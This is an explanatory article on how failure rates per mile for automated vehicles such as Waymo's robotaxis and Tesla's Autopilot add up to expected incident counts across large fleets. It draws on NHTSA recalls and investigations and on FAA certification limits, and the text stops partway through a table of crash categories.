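# How hazards that are rare per mile recur across a fleet of automated vehicles

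## Per-mile rates, exposure and the vehicles in question

Automated vehicles are road vehicles in which software does some or all of the driving. Engineers, insurers and regulators usually measure their safety by the number of crashes or other failures per mile driven. This rate lets them compare a small fleet with a large one, or software with human drivers. To estimate how many failures to expect next month, an operator also needs to know how many miles the fleet will drive. A failure that is too rare per mile to appear in a long test program can still happen routinely in a fleet of thousands of cars.

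Suppose, hypothetically, that a car in city traffic meets a loose horse in its lane once every 10 million miles on average. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, equates 170 million miles with 200 human lifetimes of driving (Waymo, 2026), or about 850,000 miles per lifetime. At that rate, about one driver in twelve would ever meet a loose horse. A test program of 1 million miles would have about a 90% chance of not meeting one. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would meet one about every two and a half weeks, or 21 times a year.

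Human drivers also encounter rare hazards in large numbers. They drove 3.2 trillion miles in the United States in 2022, according to Waymo's Safety Impact page, so at the same rate they would encounter about 320,000 horses a year. Those encounters would be spread across hundreds of thousands of people with different eyesight and habits, and hardly anyone would have two. All 21 of the fleet's encounters involve the same company and more or less the same software.

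### Who supervises the driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver must supervise at all times and take over when it errs. Openpilot, from comma.ai, is a Level 2 system that customers use in their own cars. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all of the driving within set conditions, with no human supervising from the driver's seat. In uncommon situations, Waymo's software can contact a human agent for more information about the scene, but the agent does not watch the road continuously.

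Whether a vehicle has a human driver affects what its crash count measures. A robotaxi has no driver to catch software errors. A crash with driver assistance engaged usually requires both a software error and a driver who fails to catch it, so the errors may be far more common than the crashes.

The operational design domain of an ADS is the set of places, road types, weather and speeds in which its developer allows it to drive. In October 2026, Waymo was serving an area of 24 square miles in Las Vegas (Waymo, 2026), and none of the cities in its crash data gets much snow. An operator can also tighten the conditions later. During a recall over flooded roads in spring 2026, Waymo added weather-related limits and updated its maps as a stopgap, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Because these conditions determine which hazards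 a fleet can encounter, a good safety record in Phoenix provides no evidence of how the fleet would handle icy roads.

Before release, developers look for failures on closed tracks, in simulation, on public roads with a safety driver, and in recorded data. For recorded data, they train the model on most of their driving recordings and test it on the rest, called a held-out test set. This gives a fairer measure of the model's errors, because a model can score well on its training data simply by fitting it closely. The result is an error rate per clip rather than per mile, say 3 errors in 10,000 clips. It depends on how the clips were chosen, and they may not include a rare hazard such as a horse.

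### Incidents, encounters and exposure

An encounter is any occasion on which a vehicle meets the situation in question, whether or not it handles it well. An incident is an event of a stated kind, such as a collision with the horse. The link between them is the conditional failure probability, the chance that the system mishandles the situation given that it has met it. Suppose that the fleet's software mishandles one horse in four:

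incident rate = encounter rate × conditional failure probability = (1 per 10 million miles) × ¼ = 1 per 40 million miles

Exposure is the amount of driving in which the hazard could be met, usually counted in miles. At 4 million miles a week it comes to 208 million miles a year, and

expected count = incident rate × exposure = 208 million ÷ 40 million ≈ 5 incidents a year.

The expected count is an average to plan for. Actual yearly counts will vary around it, following a Poisson distribution if the incidents are independent.

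People quote rates as incidents per million miles or as miles per incident. The second form can mislead because the same difference in miles can represent different reductions in crash rate. Waymo's page illustrates this with an example from the RAVE checklist, a set of recommended practices for studies of this kind. A system that drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000 has cut crashes per mile by 25%, while one that drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000 has cut them by 50%, though the difference is 250,000 miles in both cases. Incidents per million miles avoid this problem, and multiplying that rate by millions of miles driven gives an expected count.

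### Which crashes, which miles, which software

A per-mile rate is meaningful only if the incidents and the miles come from the same driving. Mismatches are easy to make, and some are large.

A crash rate depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. Police in the United States recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving about 10.5 million vehicles. Over 3.2 trillion miles, that is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles and its own miles, so 3.3 is the fair comparison, as Waymo points out. Using 1.9 makes the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is. Other errors can favor either the company or human drivers. Underreporting favors human drivers, because robotaxi operators must report even minor contact, while NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes among human drivers are never reported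 to the police. Waymo adjusts the human rate for this when comparing crashes with any injury, but not when comparing crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries.

Many failures involve no crash. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its software because cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and it said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Those events do not affect an injury-crash rate.

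The relevant miles for a per-mile rate are those on which the incident could have occurred. For closed freeway lanes, those are freeway miles. Dividing by all miles, most of them on city streets, would make the problem look smaller than it is. The relevant miles also depend on who is at risk. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Those miles count toward the risk to pedestrians but not to passengers.

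Software is the hardest part to match because it keeps changing. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that smaller portions would have less statistical power and that safety researchers have long grouped different versions of a technology, even from different manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the service's overall effect, but it works badly for a single fault. If last month's update introduced a problem with horses, the relevant exposure is the roughly 17 million miles driven last month, not the hundreds of millions before it.

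### What the regulator does

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires manufacturers and operators of both ADS and Level 2 vehicles to report certain crashes. The current version took effect on June 16, 2025, according to the Department of Transportation. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* summarizes the rule: a company must report a crash if the system was engaged in the 30 seconds before it and the crash led to, for example, a death, a trip to hospital or an airbag deployment. Some reports are due within five days, and other ADS crashes go into monthly reports. NHTSA calls these reports a primary source of information about potential defects. However, it found that under earlier versions of the order, companies had filed Level 2 crashes as ADS crashes and vice versa, which puts incidents in the numerator of the wrong per-mile rate.

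NHTSA can open an investigation when crashes or complaints point to a defect. Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the agency opened one into comma.ai and openpilot after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11.

A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy, which the agency then acknowledges. For an ADS, the remedy is often a software update, and the cars may never leave service. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles whose software could take them into freeway construction zones at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving in May, its Safety Board decided on a recall on June 8, 2026, and engineers began updating the cars on June 16. Freeway trips resumed on June 25, and by June 29 every car capable of driverless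 operation had the new software. Waymo sent no owner letters because it owns all of the cars.

A company can file a recall before or after it has fixed the problem, and it may limit the conditions in which its vehicles operate until a fix is ready. Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, 2026. One concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished the update for it on November 6. The other concerned the closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no remedy for that problem yet and had stopped driving on freeways.

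If the failures continue after the remedy, NHTSA can open a recall query to investigate whether the remedy worked. Waymo's school-bus recall led to one. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars would stop for a school bus and then drive on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. All of the affected vehicles had new software by the time of that report, in December 2025. The query, opened in November 2026, covered nearly 3,000 vehicles. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal.

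### The scale of driving

Waymo publishes its rider-only miles, its term for miles driven with no human driver in the vehicle. The last column of the table applies the invented rate of one horse per 10 million miles.

| Through | Rider-only miles | Expected encounters with the horse |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 22.2 million | 2 |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 17 |
| March 2026 | more than 220 million | 22 |
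| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 27 |

The fleet added about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or just under 4 million a week. Waymo (2026) reported a slightly higher pace in June, at more than 4 million a week. The difference may arise because the published total covers only five metropolitan areas, and Waymo also drives in others. Phoenix accounts for 92.1 million miles of that total and Atlanta for 8.6 million, so the expected number of horses in Atlanta alone is still below one.

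The latest fleet figure comes from the November recalls, which cover 4,488 vehicles, apparently all of Waymo's driverless cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. If each car still drives roughly 1,000 miles a week, that fleet would cover 20 million miles a week and encounter a horse twice a week, even if horses were no more common than before.

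Comma.ai's openpilot software runs in cars that its customers own, whereas Waymo can count its own miles and tell which software each car was running. Calculating a crash rate for openpilot would require dividing the five crashes under investigation by the miles that drivers covered with the system engaged.

### From rare in testing to rare in operation

A hazard that is rare in testing may not be rare in operation, though much reassurance about automated vehicles rests on the inference that it will be. A clean test supports a low rate per mile only if the test covered enough miles in which the hazard could have appeared. That rate must then hold for the roads, weather and software of the deployed fleet. Even if it does, a hazard that is rare per mile may not be rare per month across the fleet. This has some bearing on regulation, because NHTSA is planning a rule on how to assess ADS performance.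 According to the Office of Management and Budget's entry, the rule is expected to include repeatable tests of driving competence and metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes".

Waymo draws a more reassuring conclusion from its scale. It argues that at millions of miles a week, hard situations such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car happen regularly, and that its crash rates could not be so far below those of human drivers if the software handled them badly. This is a fair argument for situations common enough to affect the overall crash rate, but it is much weaker for the horse. Even if all 27 expected encounters had ended in an injury, they would account for only 0.1 of the 0.67 injury crashes per million miles that Waymo reports.

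## From a rate per mile to an expected number of incidents

The multiplication that turned one horse per 10 million miles into 21 encounters a year works for any kind of incident, and it assumes very little. Suppose that each mile a fleet drives carries a small probability r of an incident. The expected count over m miles is the sum of those probabilities:

expected count = r + r + … + r = r × m

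Averages add up whether or not the events affect one another, so this holds even if one incident makes the next more likely.

The chance of having at least one incident takes more work, because it depends on how the incidents fall. If they are independent, the fleet completes all m miles without one with probability (1 − r)^m. When r is small, this is almost exactly exp(−r × m), where exp is the exponential function, so

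chance of at least one incident = 1 − exp(−r × m)

The same reasoning gives the rest of the Poisson distribution. With an expected count of N, the probability of exactly k incidents is exp(−N) × N^k ÷ k!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. These formulas depend only on the expected count, so a hazard that occurs on average once per million miles has the same chance of appearing at least once in a million miles, 63%, as a once-per-billion-mile hazard has in a billion miles.

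At a rate of r incidents per mile, the average distance between incidents is 1 ÷ r miles. Dividing that distance by the fleet's weekly mileage gives the average number of weeks between incidents.

### Constant rates, independent events and like miles

The Poisson formula assumes that the rate stays constant, that incidents are independent and that every mile is equally risky, none of which is exactly true of real driving.

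Rates change with the season. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives US rates of 1.03 deaths per 100 million miles in February 2025 and 1.19 in August. If someone has measured the change, the operator can calculate the expected count for each month, add the counts, and put the total into the formula. An unnoticed change, such as one that follows a software update, is much harder to handle because the operator will keep applying the old rate to the new miles.

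The risk per mile varies even more by place. Rhode Island had 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025 and New Mexico had 1.59, by the same estimate. Applying the national average of 1.10 to both states would give more than twice the actual number of deaths in Rhode Island and about 30% too few in New Mexico. Waymo (2023) lists road type, traffic, pedestrian density, weather and hours of operation among the conditions that a fair comparison must account for, and a forecast must account for them too.

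Independence between incidents is doubtful when cars share software, because one fault can cause several incidents close together. This clustering doesn't change the expected count, but it makes both long quiet spells and sudden bursts more likely than the Poisson formula predicts.

### A hazard met once in 100 million miles

The table applies the formulas to four rates and three amounts of driving. One of these amounts, 200 million miles, is roughly what Waymo's fleet now drives in a year. The last column uses all US driving in 2025, 3.32 trillion miles by NHTSA's figures. Each cell gives the expected number of incidents, with the chance of at least one in brackets unless that chance is close to 100%.

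| Average rate | 1-million-mile test | 200-million-mile year | All US driving in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1 million miles | 1 (63%) | 200 | 3.3 million |
| One in 10 million miles | 0.1 (10%) | 20 | 332,000 |
| One in 100 million miles | 0.01 (1%) | 2 (86%) | 33,200 |
| One in 1 billion miles | 0.001 (0.1%) | 0.2 (18%) | 3,320 |

Take the hazard that causes an incident once in 100 million miles. In a year of 200 million miles,

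expected count = 200 million ÷ 100 million = 2

chance of at least one = 1 − exp(−2) = 1 − 0.135 ≈ 86%

The chance of exactly one incident is 27%, and so is the chance of exactly two. About one year in seven would have no incidents, and about one in seven would have four or more. The test program has a 1% chance of revealing the hazard. If cars all over the country had the same problem, there would be an incident about every 16 minutes.

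The mean time between incidents for this fleet is six months, but the gaps vary widely. About 37% of them would last longer than six months, and about 15% would last less than one month. An operator that had two incidents within four weeks would want to investigate, but the timing alone would be weak evidence that anything had changed.

A short test measures common incidents reasonably well. Waymo had two collisions of the kind that drivers would normally report to the police in its first million rider-only miles. If the true rate was two per million miles, another million miles would have had a 14% chance of producing none and a 5% chance of producing five or more. So the first million miles gave a rough idea of how often the cars had ordinary collisions, but had almost no chance of including any of the incidents in the bottom two rows of the table.

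### When the fleet is growing

A growing fleet can have a better rate and more incidents at the same time. The change in the count is the product of two ratios:

new count ÷ old count = (new rate ÷ old rate) × (new miles ÷ old miles)

The expected number of incidents falls only if the rate per mile falls by a larger factor than the miles grow. The rate has to fall by more than half when the miles double, and by more than 80% when they grow fivefold.

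Human drivers in the United States easily met this condition in 2025 because their mileage hardly grew. They drove 0.9% more than in 2024, but the death rate fell from 1.19 to 1.10 per 100 million miles, so deaths fell by 6.7%.

Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* cites a report that the company wanted to expand its robotaxi fleet from roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 to 8,000 by the end of that year and 20,000 by the end of 2027. If each car keeps driving the same distance, Waymo would need to cut its incident rate by about 11% every month for 14 months to keep the number of incidents level. The hazard that causes two incidents a year at a rate of one per 100 million miles would have to fall to one per 500 million miles. A good fix can achieve that for one kind of hazard, but cutting the rate of all incidents together by as much is probably much harder.

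Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on the two ratios so far in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They compared 2024 with 2025 for automated vehicles on US public roads, excluding Level 2 driver assistance. They took the incidents from the crash reports that companies file with NHTSA and estimated the miles themselves.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
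|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 537 | 1,021 | × 1.9 |
| Miles | about 57 million | about 187 million | × 3.3 |
| Incidents per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 | × 0.58 |

Although the rate fell by 42%, the count nearly doubled. To keep the count at 537, the rate would have had to fall to about 2.9 per million miles.

The mileage is the weak part of this calculation. For 2024, Mengesha and colleagues interpolated between totals from the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group. Those totals stopped in May 2025, so for the rest of that year they divided Waymo's cumulative mileage, about 170 million, by Waymo's share of the industry. They averaged two figures for that share, 49% of the trade group's miles and 68% of NHTSA's crash reports. Using 49% alone would give about 234 million industry miles in 2025 and 4.4 incidents per million miles, while using 68% alone would give about 137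 million miles and 7.5 incidents per million. The 68% is hard to defend because it matches Waymo's share of miles only if Waymo's cars crash exactly as often per mile as everyone else's. Either share gives a rate below 9.4 per million.

The paper allows for errors of this size. It uses rough judgments for its 95% ranges, which extend by a factor of 1.1 in either direction for each incident count and 1.5 for each mileage. A simulation that drew values from those ranges gave a 91% probability that miles rose while the rate fell, a combination the paper labels "Mitigating". It gave a 2.1% probability that both rose, and the remaining 6.9% could not be classified. The same ranges imply a change in the rate of between a 68% fall and a 4% rise, whereas the count grew by a factor of between 1.7 and 2.2. The growth in the count is therefore more certain than the fall in the rate, although the "Mitigating"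 label depends on that fall.

This figure is a count of reports, however, and most of them concern property damage rather than injuries. Two companies may report the same crash. The reporting rules also changed partway through (Waymo, 2025), which can change the count even if the driving stays the same.

Mengesha and colleagues add that their figures are gross, and that a full analysis would subtract the crashes people would have had driving the same miles. Waymo makes this comparison for its own fleet. It estimates that its cars have 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have in the same conditions, and that at 4 million miles a week they prevent about one such crash every eight days. Those estimates imply that the cars avoid about 46 serious crashes a year and still have about four. Both numbers grow with the fleet, so incidents can become more frequent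 even while the cars prevent more crashes.

The subtraction is generous in treating every robotaxi mile as a replacement for a human-driven one, including the many miles that Waymo's cars drive without a passenger. Some of those empty miles replace a taxi driver's empty miles, but someone driving their own car would not have driven them.

### How aviation sets its limits

Aviation regulators also have to account for how rare failures add up across a fleet, and they define acceptable risk over the whole fleet's life. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular for makers of large airplanes, defines a "catastrophic" failure condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. The maker must show that every such condition is "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects it to occur during the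 total operational life of all airplanes of that type. The corresponding probability is on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, or at most about once in a billion hours.

The FAA sets looser limits for less severe failures. The last two columns of the table below apply these limits to a car fleet, assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour, at which 200 million miles take 8 million hours.

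| FAA term | Expected over the life of a type | Upper limit per hour | In miles, at 25 mph | Expected count in 200 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | One or more times on each airplane | 10⁻³ | One in 25,000 | 8,000 |
| Remote | Several times across a number of airplanes | 10⁻⁵ | One in 2.5 million | 80 |
| Extremely remote | A few times across all airplanes | 10⁻⁷ | One in 250 million | 0.8 |
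| Extremely improbable | Not on any airplane | 10⁻⁹ | One in 25 billion | 0.008 |

The number 10⁻⁹ dates from the certification of Concorde, the supersonic airliner. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that 10% of these came from faults in the design of the airplane's systems. They concluded that a new airplane should have fewer than one such accident in 10 million hours from all its systems together. Checking the combined total proved impractical, so they assumed that an airplane had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each of them a hundredth of the allowance:

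10⁻⁶ × 10% ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

*AMJ 25.1309*, the European counterpart of the FAA's circular, starts from the same accident rate and the same 10%. The figure of 100 conditions was a round number chosen for convenience. The FAA has kept the result because airplanes certified under this approach have proved acceptably safe in service.

The FAA would like no large airplane ever to have a catastrophic failure, but it certifies one type at a time, so it asks each applicant to consider all the airplanes of that type. A limit based on the risk to a single airplane would allow far too many accidents. If a failure occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, an airplane that flies 50,000 hours in its life has a 1 in 200 chance of having one, which might seem tolerable to the owner of one airplane. But 2,000 such airplanes fly 100 million hours in total, so the type would be expected to have ten of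 these accidents. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, each airplane's chance is 1 in 20,000, and the expected number of accidents for the type is 0.1.

Even this assurance applies to each failure condition separately. If an airplane type actually had 100 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, it would be expected to have ten catastrophic accidents over its life. The FAA says that its values are not accident-rate goals.

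### The same reasoning for a car fleet

Applying the FAA's definition to cars requires an estimate of the fleet's lifetime mileage. Waymo's planned 20,000 cars, at 1,000 miles a week each for an assumed five years, would drive 5.2 billion miles. If "not expected to occur" means an expected count of 0.1 or less over that mileage, each kind of catastrophic failure could occur at most once in 52 billion miles on average. At 25 miles per hour, that is about once in 2 billion hours, roughly twice as strict as the limit for airplanes.

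A budget like Concorde's leads to a similar figure. If a robotaxi company aimed for a tenth of the human death rate, or about one death per billion miles, and split that rate evenly among 100 kinds of fatal failure, each kind could cause at most one death per 100 billion miles. No company can drive enough failure-free test miles to confirm a rate that low.

Copying the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour without the reasoning behind it would allow too many crashes in a much larger fleet. If one design drove every mile in the United States, it would accumulate about 133 billion hours a year at 25 miles per hour. The limit would then allow 133 catastrophic crashes a year from each kind of failure. Keeping the expected number at 0.1 over five years would require a rate of one crash per 166 trillion miles.

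The limit also depends on which category a car crash belongs in. A crash that kills one pedestrian resembles failures in the FAA's "hazardous" category, which covers serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people. The limit for that category is 10⁻⁷ per hour. At Waymo's current mileage, this would allow 0.8 incidents a year from each kind of hazard, a hundred times as many as the limit for catastrophic failures allows.

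The FAA also prohibits any single failure from leading to a catastrophe, whatever its calculated rate, unless the failure is physically implausible or could cause a catastrophe only in conditions that are themselves extremely remote. A calculated rate of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. For complex software, the FAA and manufacturers also rely on development assurance, a set of structured checks on how engineers specify, write and verify the software.

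An aviation engineer might apply these restrictions to the loose horse. At 25 miles per hour, one horse per 10 million miles is one per 400,000 hours, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only "remote" on the FAA's scale. If one software error were enough to turn that encounter into a catastrophic crash, the engineer would have to remove the error or add a second, independent safeguard, despite the rarity of horses.

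### Large counts and bad drivers

One objection is that this is trivial, because any small rate multiplied by enough miles gives a large count, whoever is driving. For human driving, the 2025 rate was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the second-lowest on record, yet an estimated 36,640 people died. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* puts deaths for January to March 2026 at 7,770, which is 4.3% fewer than a year earlier but still about 86 a day.

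This is correct for comparing drivers. The US death rate in 2014 was 1.08, almost the same as in 2025, but there were about 3,900 fewer deaths in 2014, mainly because Americans drove less. The higher total in 2025 doesn't mean that drivers had become 12% worse. Likewise, if automated cars drove every mile in the country at half the human death rate, they would be involved in about 18,000 deaths a year. Fatal robotaxi crashes would be in the news about 50 times a day, even though the cars would be preventing about 18,000 deaths a year.

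Small counts can also make a fleet look safer than it is. A fleet that drove 200 million miles a year at exactly the human death rate would average 2.2 deaths a year. If each death is treated as a separate event, the fleet would have an 11% chance of a year with no deaths.

An incident count cannot show whether automated vehicles drive better than people without the miles driven and a human rate for similar roads, but an operator can use it to plan. A failure that occurs once in 100 million miles has a 1% chance of appearing in a million-mile test, and a company that drives no further may reasonably regard it as hypothetical. A company whose fleet drives 200 million miles a year should expect two such failures a year, and it needs people who know how to respond before the first one happens. If the fleet then grows fivefold and nobody fixes the fault, those people will deal with one about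 every five weeks on average.

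## Driver-assistance crashes into stopped emergency vehicles

Crashes into stopped emergency vehicles by Teslas using Autopilot were about as rare as the once-in-100-million-mile failure above. Autopilot is a Level 2 driver-assistance system that combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that follows the traffic ahead. Between January 2018 and January 2022, Teslas with Autopilot or its cruise control engaged hit stopped emergency and road-maintenance vehicles on US highways at least sixteen times. Very few owners had such a crash, but by 2021 there was one every six or seven weeks across the fleet.

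### Sixteen crashes in four years

NHTSA opened investigation PE21-020 in August 2021 after identifying eleven crashes in which a Tesla struck a vehicle at a scene where first responders were working. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021). Most happened after dark, at scenes with emergency lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board.

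NHTSA had revised its list of crashes by June 2022, when it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, covering about 830,000 cars. Its *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) explains that investigators dropped a crash in Laguna Beach, California, because the struck vehicle was parked out of traffic with no lights on. They added six others, some involving crash attenuator trucks, which carry a cushion to protect road crews. Three of the six happened after the investigation opened. The other three were older crashes missing from the original list, so NHTSA had started with only ten of the thirteen relevant crashes now known from that period.

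There was one crash in 2018, two in 2019, four in 2020, eight in 2021 and one in January 2022. If the fleet's mileage doubled every year, a constant crash rate per mile would produce roughly this pattern. Better reporting probably also contributed, because the Standing General Order began in June 2021.

All sixteen crashes happened on controlled-access highways. In those with video, the driver would have been able to see the scene an average of 8 seconds before impact. At 70 mph, a car covers about 820 feet in that time. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard can stop in about 360 feet, so drivers usually had time to stop.

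Investigators had more detailed data for eleven of the crashes. None of those drivers took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact, although all eleven cars had detected hands on the steering wheel. Four of the cars had shown no reminder to pay attention during the last period of Autopilot use. Across all sixteen crashes, most cars gave a collision warning just before impact, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact. Counting only crashes in which Autopilot was still engaged at impact could therefore have missed many of them. This is one reason NHTSA's reporting rule uses a 30-second window.

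### The rate per car and per mile

If all 830,000 cars had been on the road for the full four years, they would have accumulated 3.3 million vehicle-years. The fleet was growing, so the real figure may be closer to half that. This gives one crash per 100,000 to 200,000 vehicle-years. At that rate, someone who drove a Tesla for 50 years would have between a 1 in 4,000 and a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting a stopped emergency or maintenance vehicle while the system was engaged.

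The rate per mile is much less certain. Tesla announced in November 2018 that its customers had driven 1 billion miles on Autopilot, but that total was worldwide, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla customers rack up 1 billion miles driven on autopilot* (2018). CleanTechnica's *Lex Fridman’s Tesla Autopilot Mileage Statistics & Charts* (2019) describes the researcher Lex Fridman's estimate of 1.88 billion miles by October 2019, which he based on Tesla's deliveries and assumptions about use. Less than two years after the first billion, Tesla's head of AI, Andrej Karpathy, gave a total of 3 billion, according to the news site Electrek. None of these figures is limited to the United States or extends to January 2022.

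The table shows what three guesses at the US mileage would imply. Its last column gives the chance that a test program of 10 million miles would include at least one such crash.

| US Autopilot miles, January 2018 to January 2022 | Basis for the guess | Miles per crash | Chance of a crash in 10 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Half of the 2 billion miles added between Tesla's two totals | 63 million | 15% |
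| 2 billion | All of those 2 billion miles | 125 million | 8% |
| 6 billion | Growth of 2 billion miles a year from mid-2020, with every mile in the US | 375 million | 3% |

Uncertainty about the mileage affects the crash rate more than chance variation in the count does. Sixteen crashes are consistent with an average of anything from 9 to 26, a factor of about three, while the mileage guesses differ by a factor of six. The rate would be higher if unreported crashes were counted, or if Autopilot miles on ordinary roads, where none of the sixteen happened, were left out. But some of the cars may have had only cruise control engaged, and if the Autopilot totals don't include those miles, the true rate would be lower.

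Polycount reports in *Tesla's vehicles have traveled one billion miles with Autopilot engaged* that Waymo had driven just over ten million miles on public roads by 2018, which was a very large test program at the time. Even the percentages in the table are too high for such a program, because test drivers are there to watch the road, and most would have braked.

### Four steps to a crash

The crash rate per mile is the product of four factors, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

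crashes per mile = scenes met per mile × chance that the system does not respond × chance that the driver does not intervene × chance of impact

The first factor is the encounter rate, and the other three multiply to give the conditional failure probability. NHTSA has not published values for any of the four, so the figures below are invented to match sixteen crashes in 2 billion miles. Many other combinations would fit equally well.

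| Step | Assumed frequency | Number in 2 billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| The car approaches a stopped vehicle in or near its lane | Once in 50,000 miles | 40,000 |
| The system does not respond in time | 1 in 5 | 8,000 |
| The driver does not intervene in time | 1 in 250 | 32 |
| The vehicles collide | 1 in 2 | 16 |

With these numbers, a 10-million-mile test program would have only an 8% chance of a crash, but it would encounter about 200 stopped vehicles and the system would miss about 40 of them. A developer would easily find the problem by recording every time a test driver had to brake for a stopped vehicle, but would probably conclude that there was no problem if it counted only crashes.

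The table also shows why crash files misrepresent how drivers usually respond. No driver in the eleven well-documented crashes acted in time, but that is largely why they crashed. In this example, 7,968 other drivers braked or steered away, so their cars never entered NHTSA's count. In a driverless car, such as those in NHTSA's 2026 letter about emergency scenes, the third factor would be 1, and the same software would cause 4,000 crashes instead of 16.

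### Why the systems discounted stopped vehicles

Radar uses the change in an echo's frequency to measure how fast an object is approaching. To a moving car, a stopped fire truck approaches at the same speed as an overhead sign, a bridge or a guardrail. Automotive radars of the period had poor angular resolution, especially vertically, so at long range they could not reliably distinguish a truck in the lane from a sign above it. Engineers therefore commonly gave little weight to echoes from stationary objects.

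A camera can help resolve the ambiguity, but the software has to recognize the object and estimate its distance. That is harder at night, among flashing lights, or when a fire truck is parked at an angle and doesn't look much like the back of a car. The software also has to decide early, because a car traveling at 70 mph needs more than 500 feet to stop comfortably.

Making the system more sensitive would also make it brake for nothing more often. Suppose a car passes ten signs, bridges and other stationary objects per mile, and its software mistakes one in a million for an obstacle. The car would brake falsely once in 100,000 miles, and a fleet of such cars would do so 20,000 times in 2 billion miles. Hard braking on a highway can cause a rear-end collision. Designers of a Level 2 system could justify letting it miss some stopped vehicles by arguing that the driver was supposed to be watching.

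NHTSA has also investigated the opposite error, unexpected braking. It closed a 2022 inquiry into 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). This is some evidence that false braking did little harm at the frequency drivers experienced, though a much more sensitive system might have done more harm.

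In *An investigation into 16 Tesla ‘Autopilot’ car crashes just got more serious*, Krisher (2022) reported that Tesla released a software update in the fall of 2021 that was meant to help Autopilot recognize emergency lights in the dark. NHTSA asked why Tesla had not issued the update as a recall.

### Why the driver fails when the system does

Estimating the third factor from how often unaided drivers miss such scenes would make it much too low. Suppose an unaided driver fails to react to a clearly visible stopped vehicle once in 10,000 times. In the 8,000 cases the system missed, that rate would give 0.8 failures to intervene and 0.4 crashes, a fortieth of the actual number.

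The calculation is wrong because it assumes the driver's failures are independent of Autopilot's. Autopilot usually works without help for long stretches, so drivers learn that they can look away. When it misses something, the driver who has to notice it may have had nothing to do for an hour. Darkness can also make a scene harder for both the camera and the driver to see.

Tesla monitored attention mainly by checking whether drivers' hands were on the wheel. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told Krisher that it is easy to have a hand on the wheel while being "completely disengaged from driving". He added that the cameras other companies use to watch drivers' eyes do not solve the problem either, because people can look at the road without taking it in. Babst Calland's *NHTSA Opens Investigation into Tesla Crashes Involving Autopilot* reports that the National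 Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot impose rules, had found overreliance on Autopilot in the earliest of the sixteen crashes, in Culver City, California.

Drivers' trust in the system can cancel out improvements in the software. If an update halves the number of stopped vehicles that the system misses, but drivers become so trusting that they are twice as likely to miss the rest, the number of crashes stays the same. NHTSA did not measure the size of this effect, but it said that driver misuse does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the misuse is foreseeable from the system's design.

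### The 467 crashes in the final analysis

NHTSA closed EA22-002 in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It set aside 489 because there was too little information, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the other 467 into three groups.

| Kind of crash | Number | What happened |
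|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 211 | The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path |
| Accidental override | 111 | The driver's steering turned off Autosteer without the driver realizing, and the car left the road |
| Low traction | 145 | The car lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left the road |

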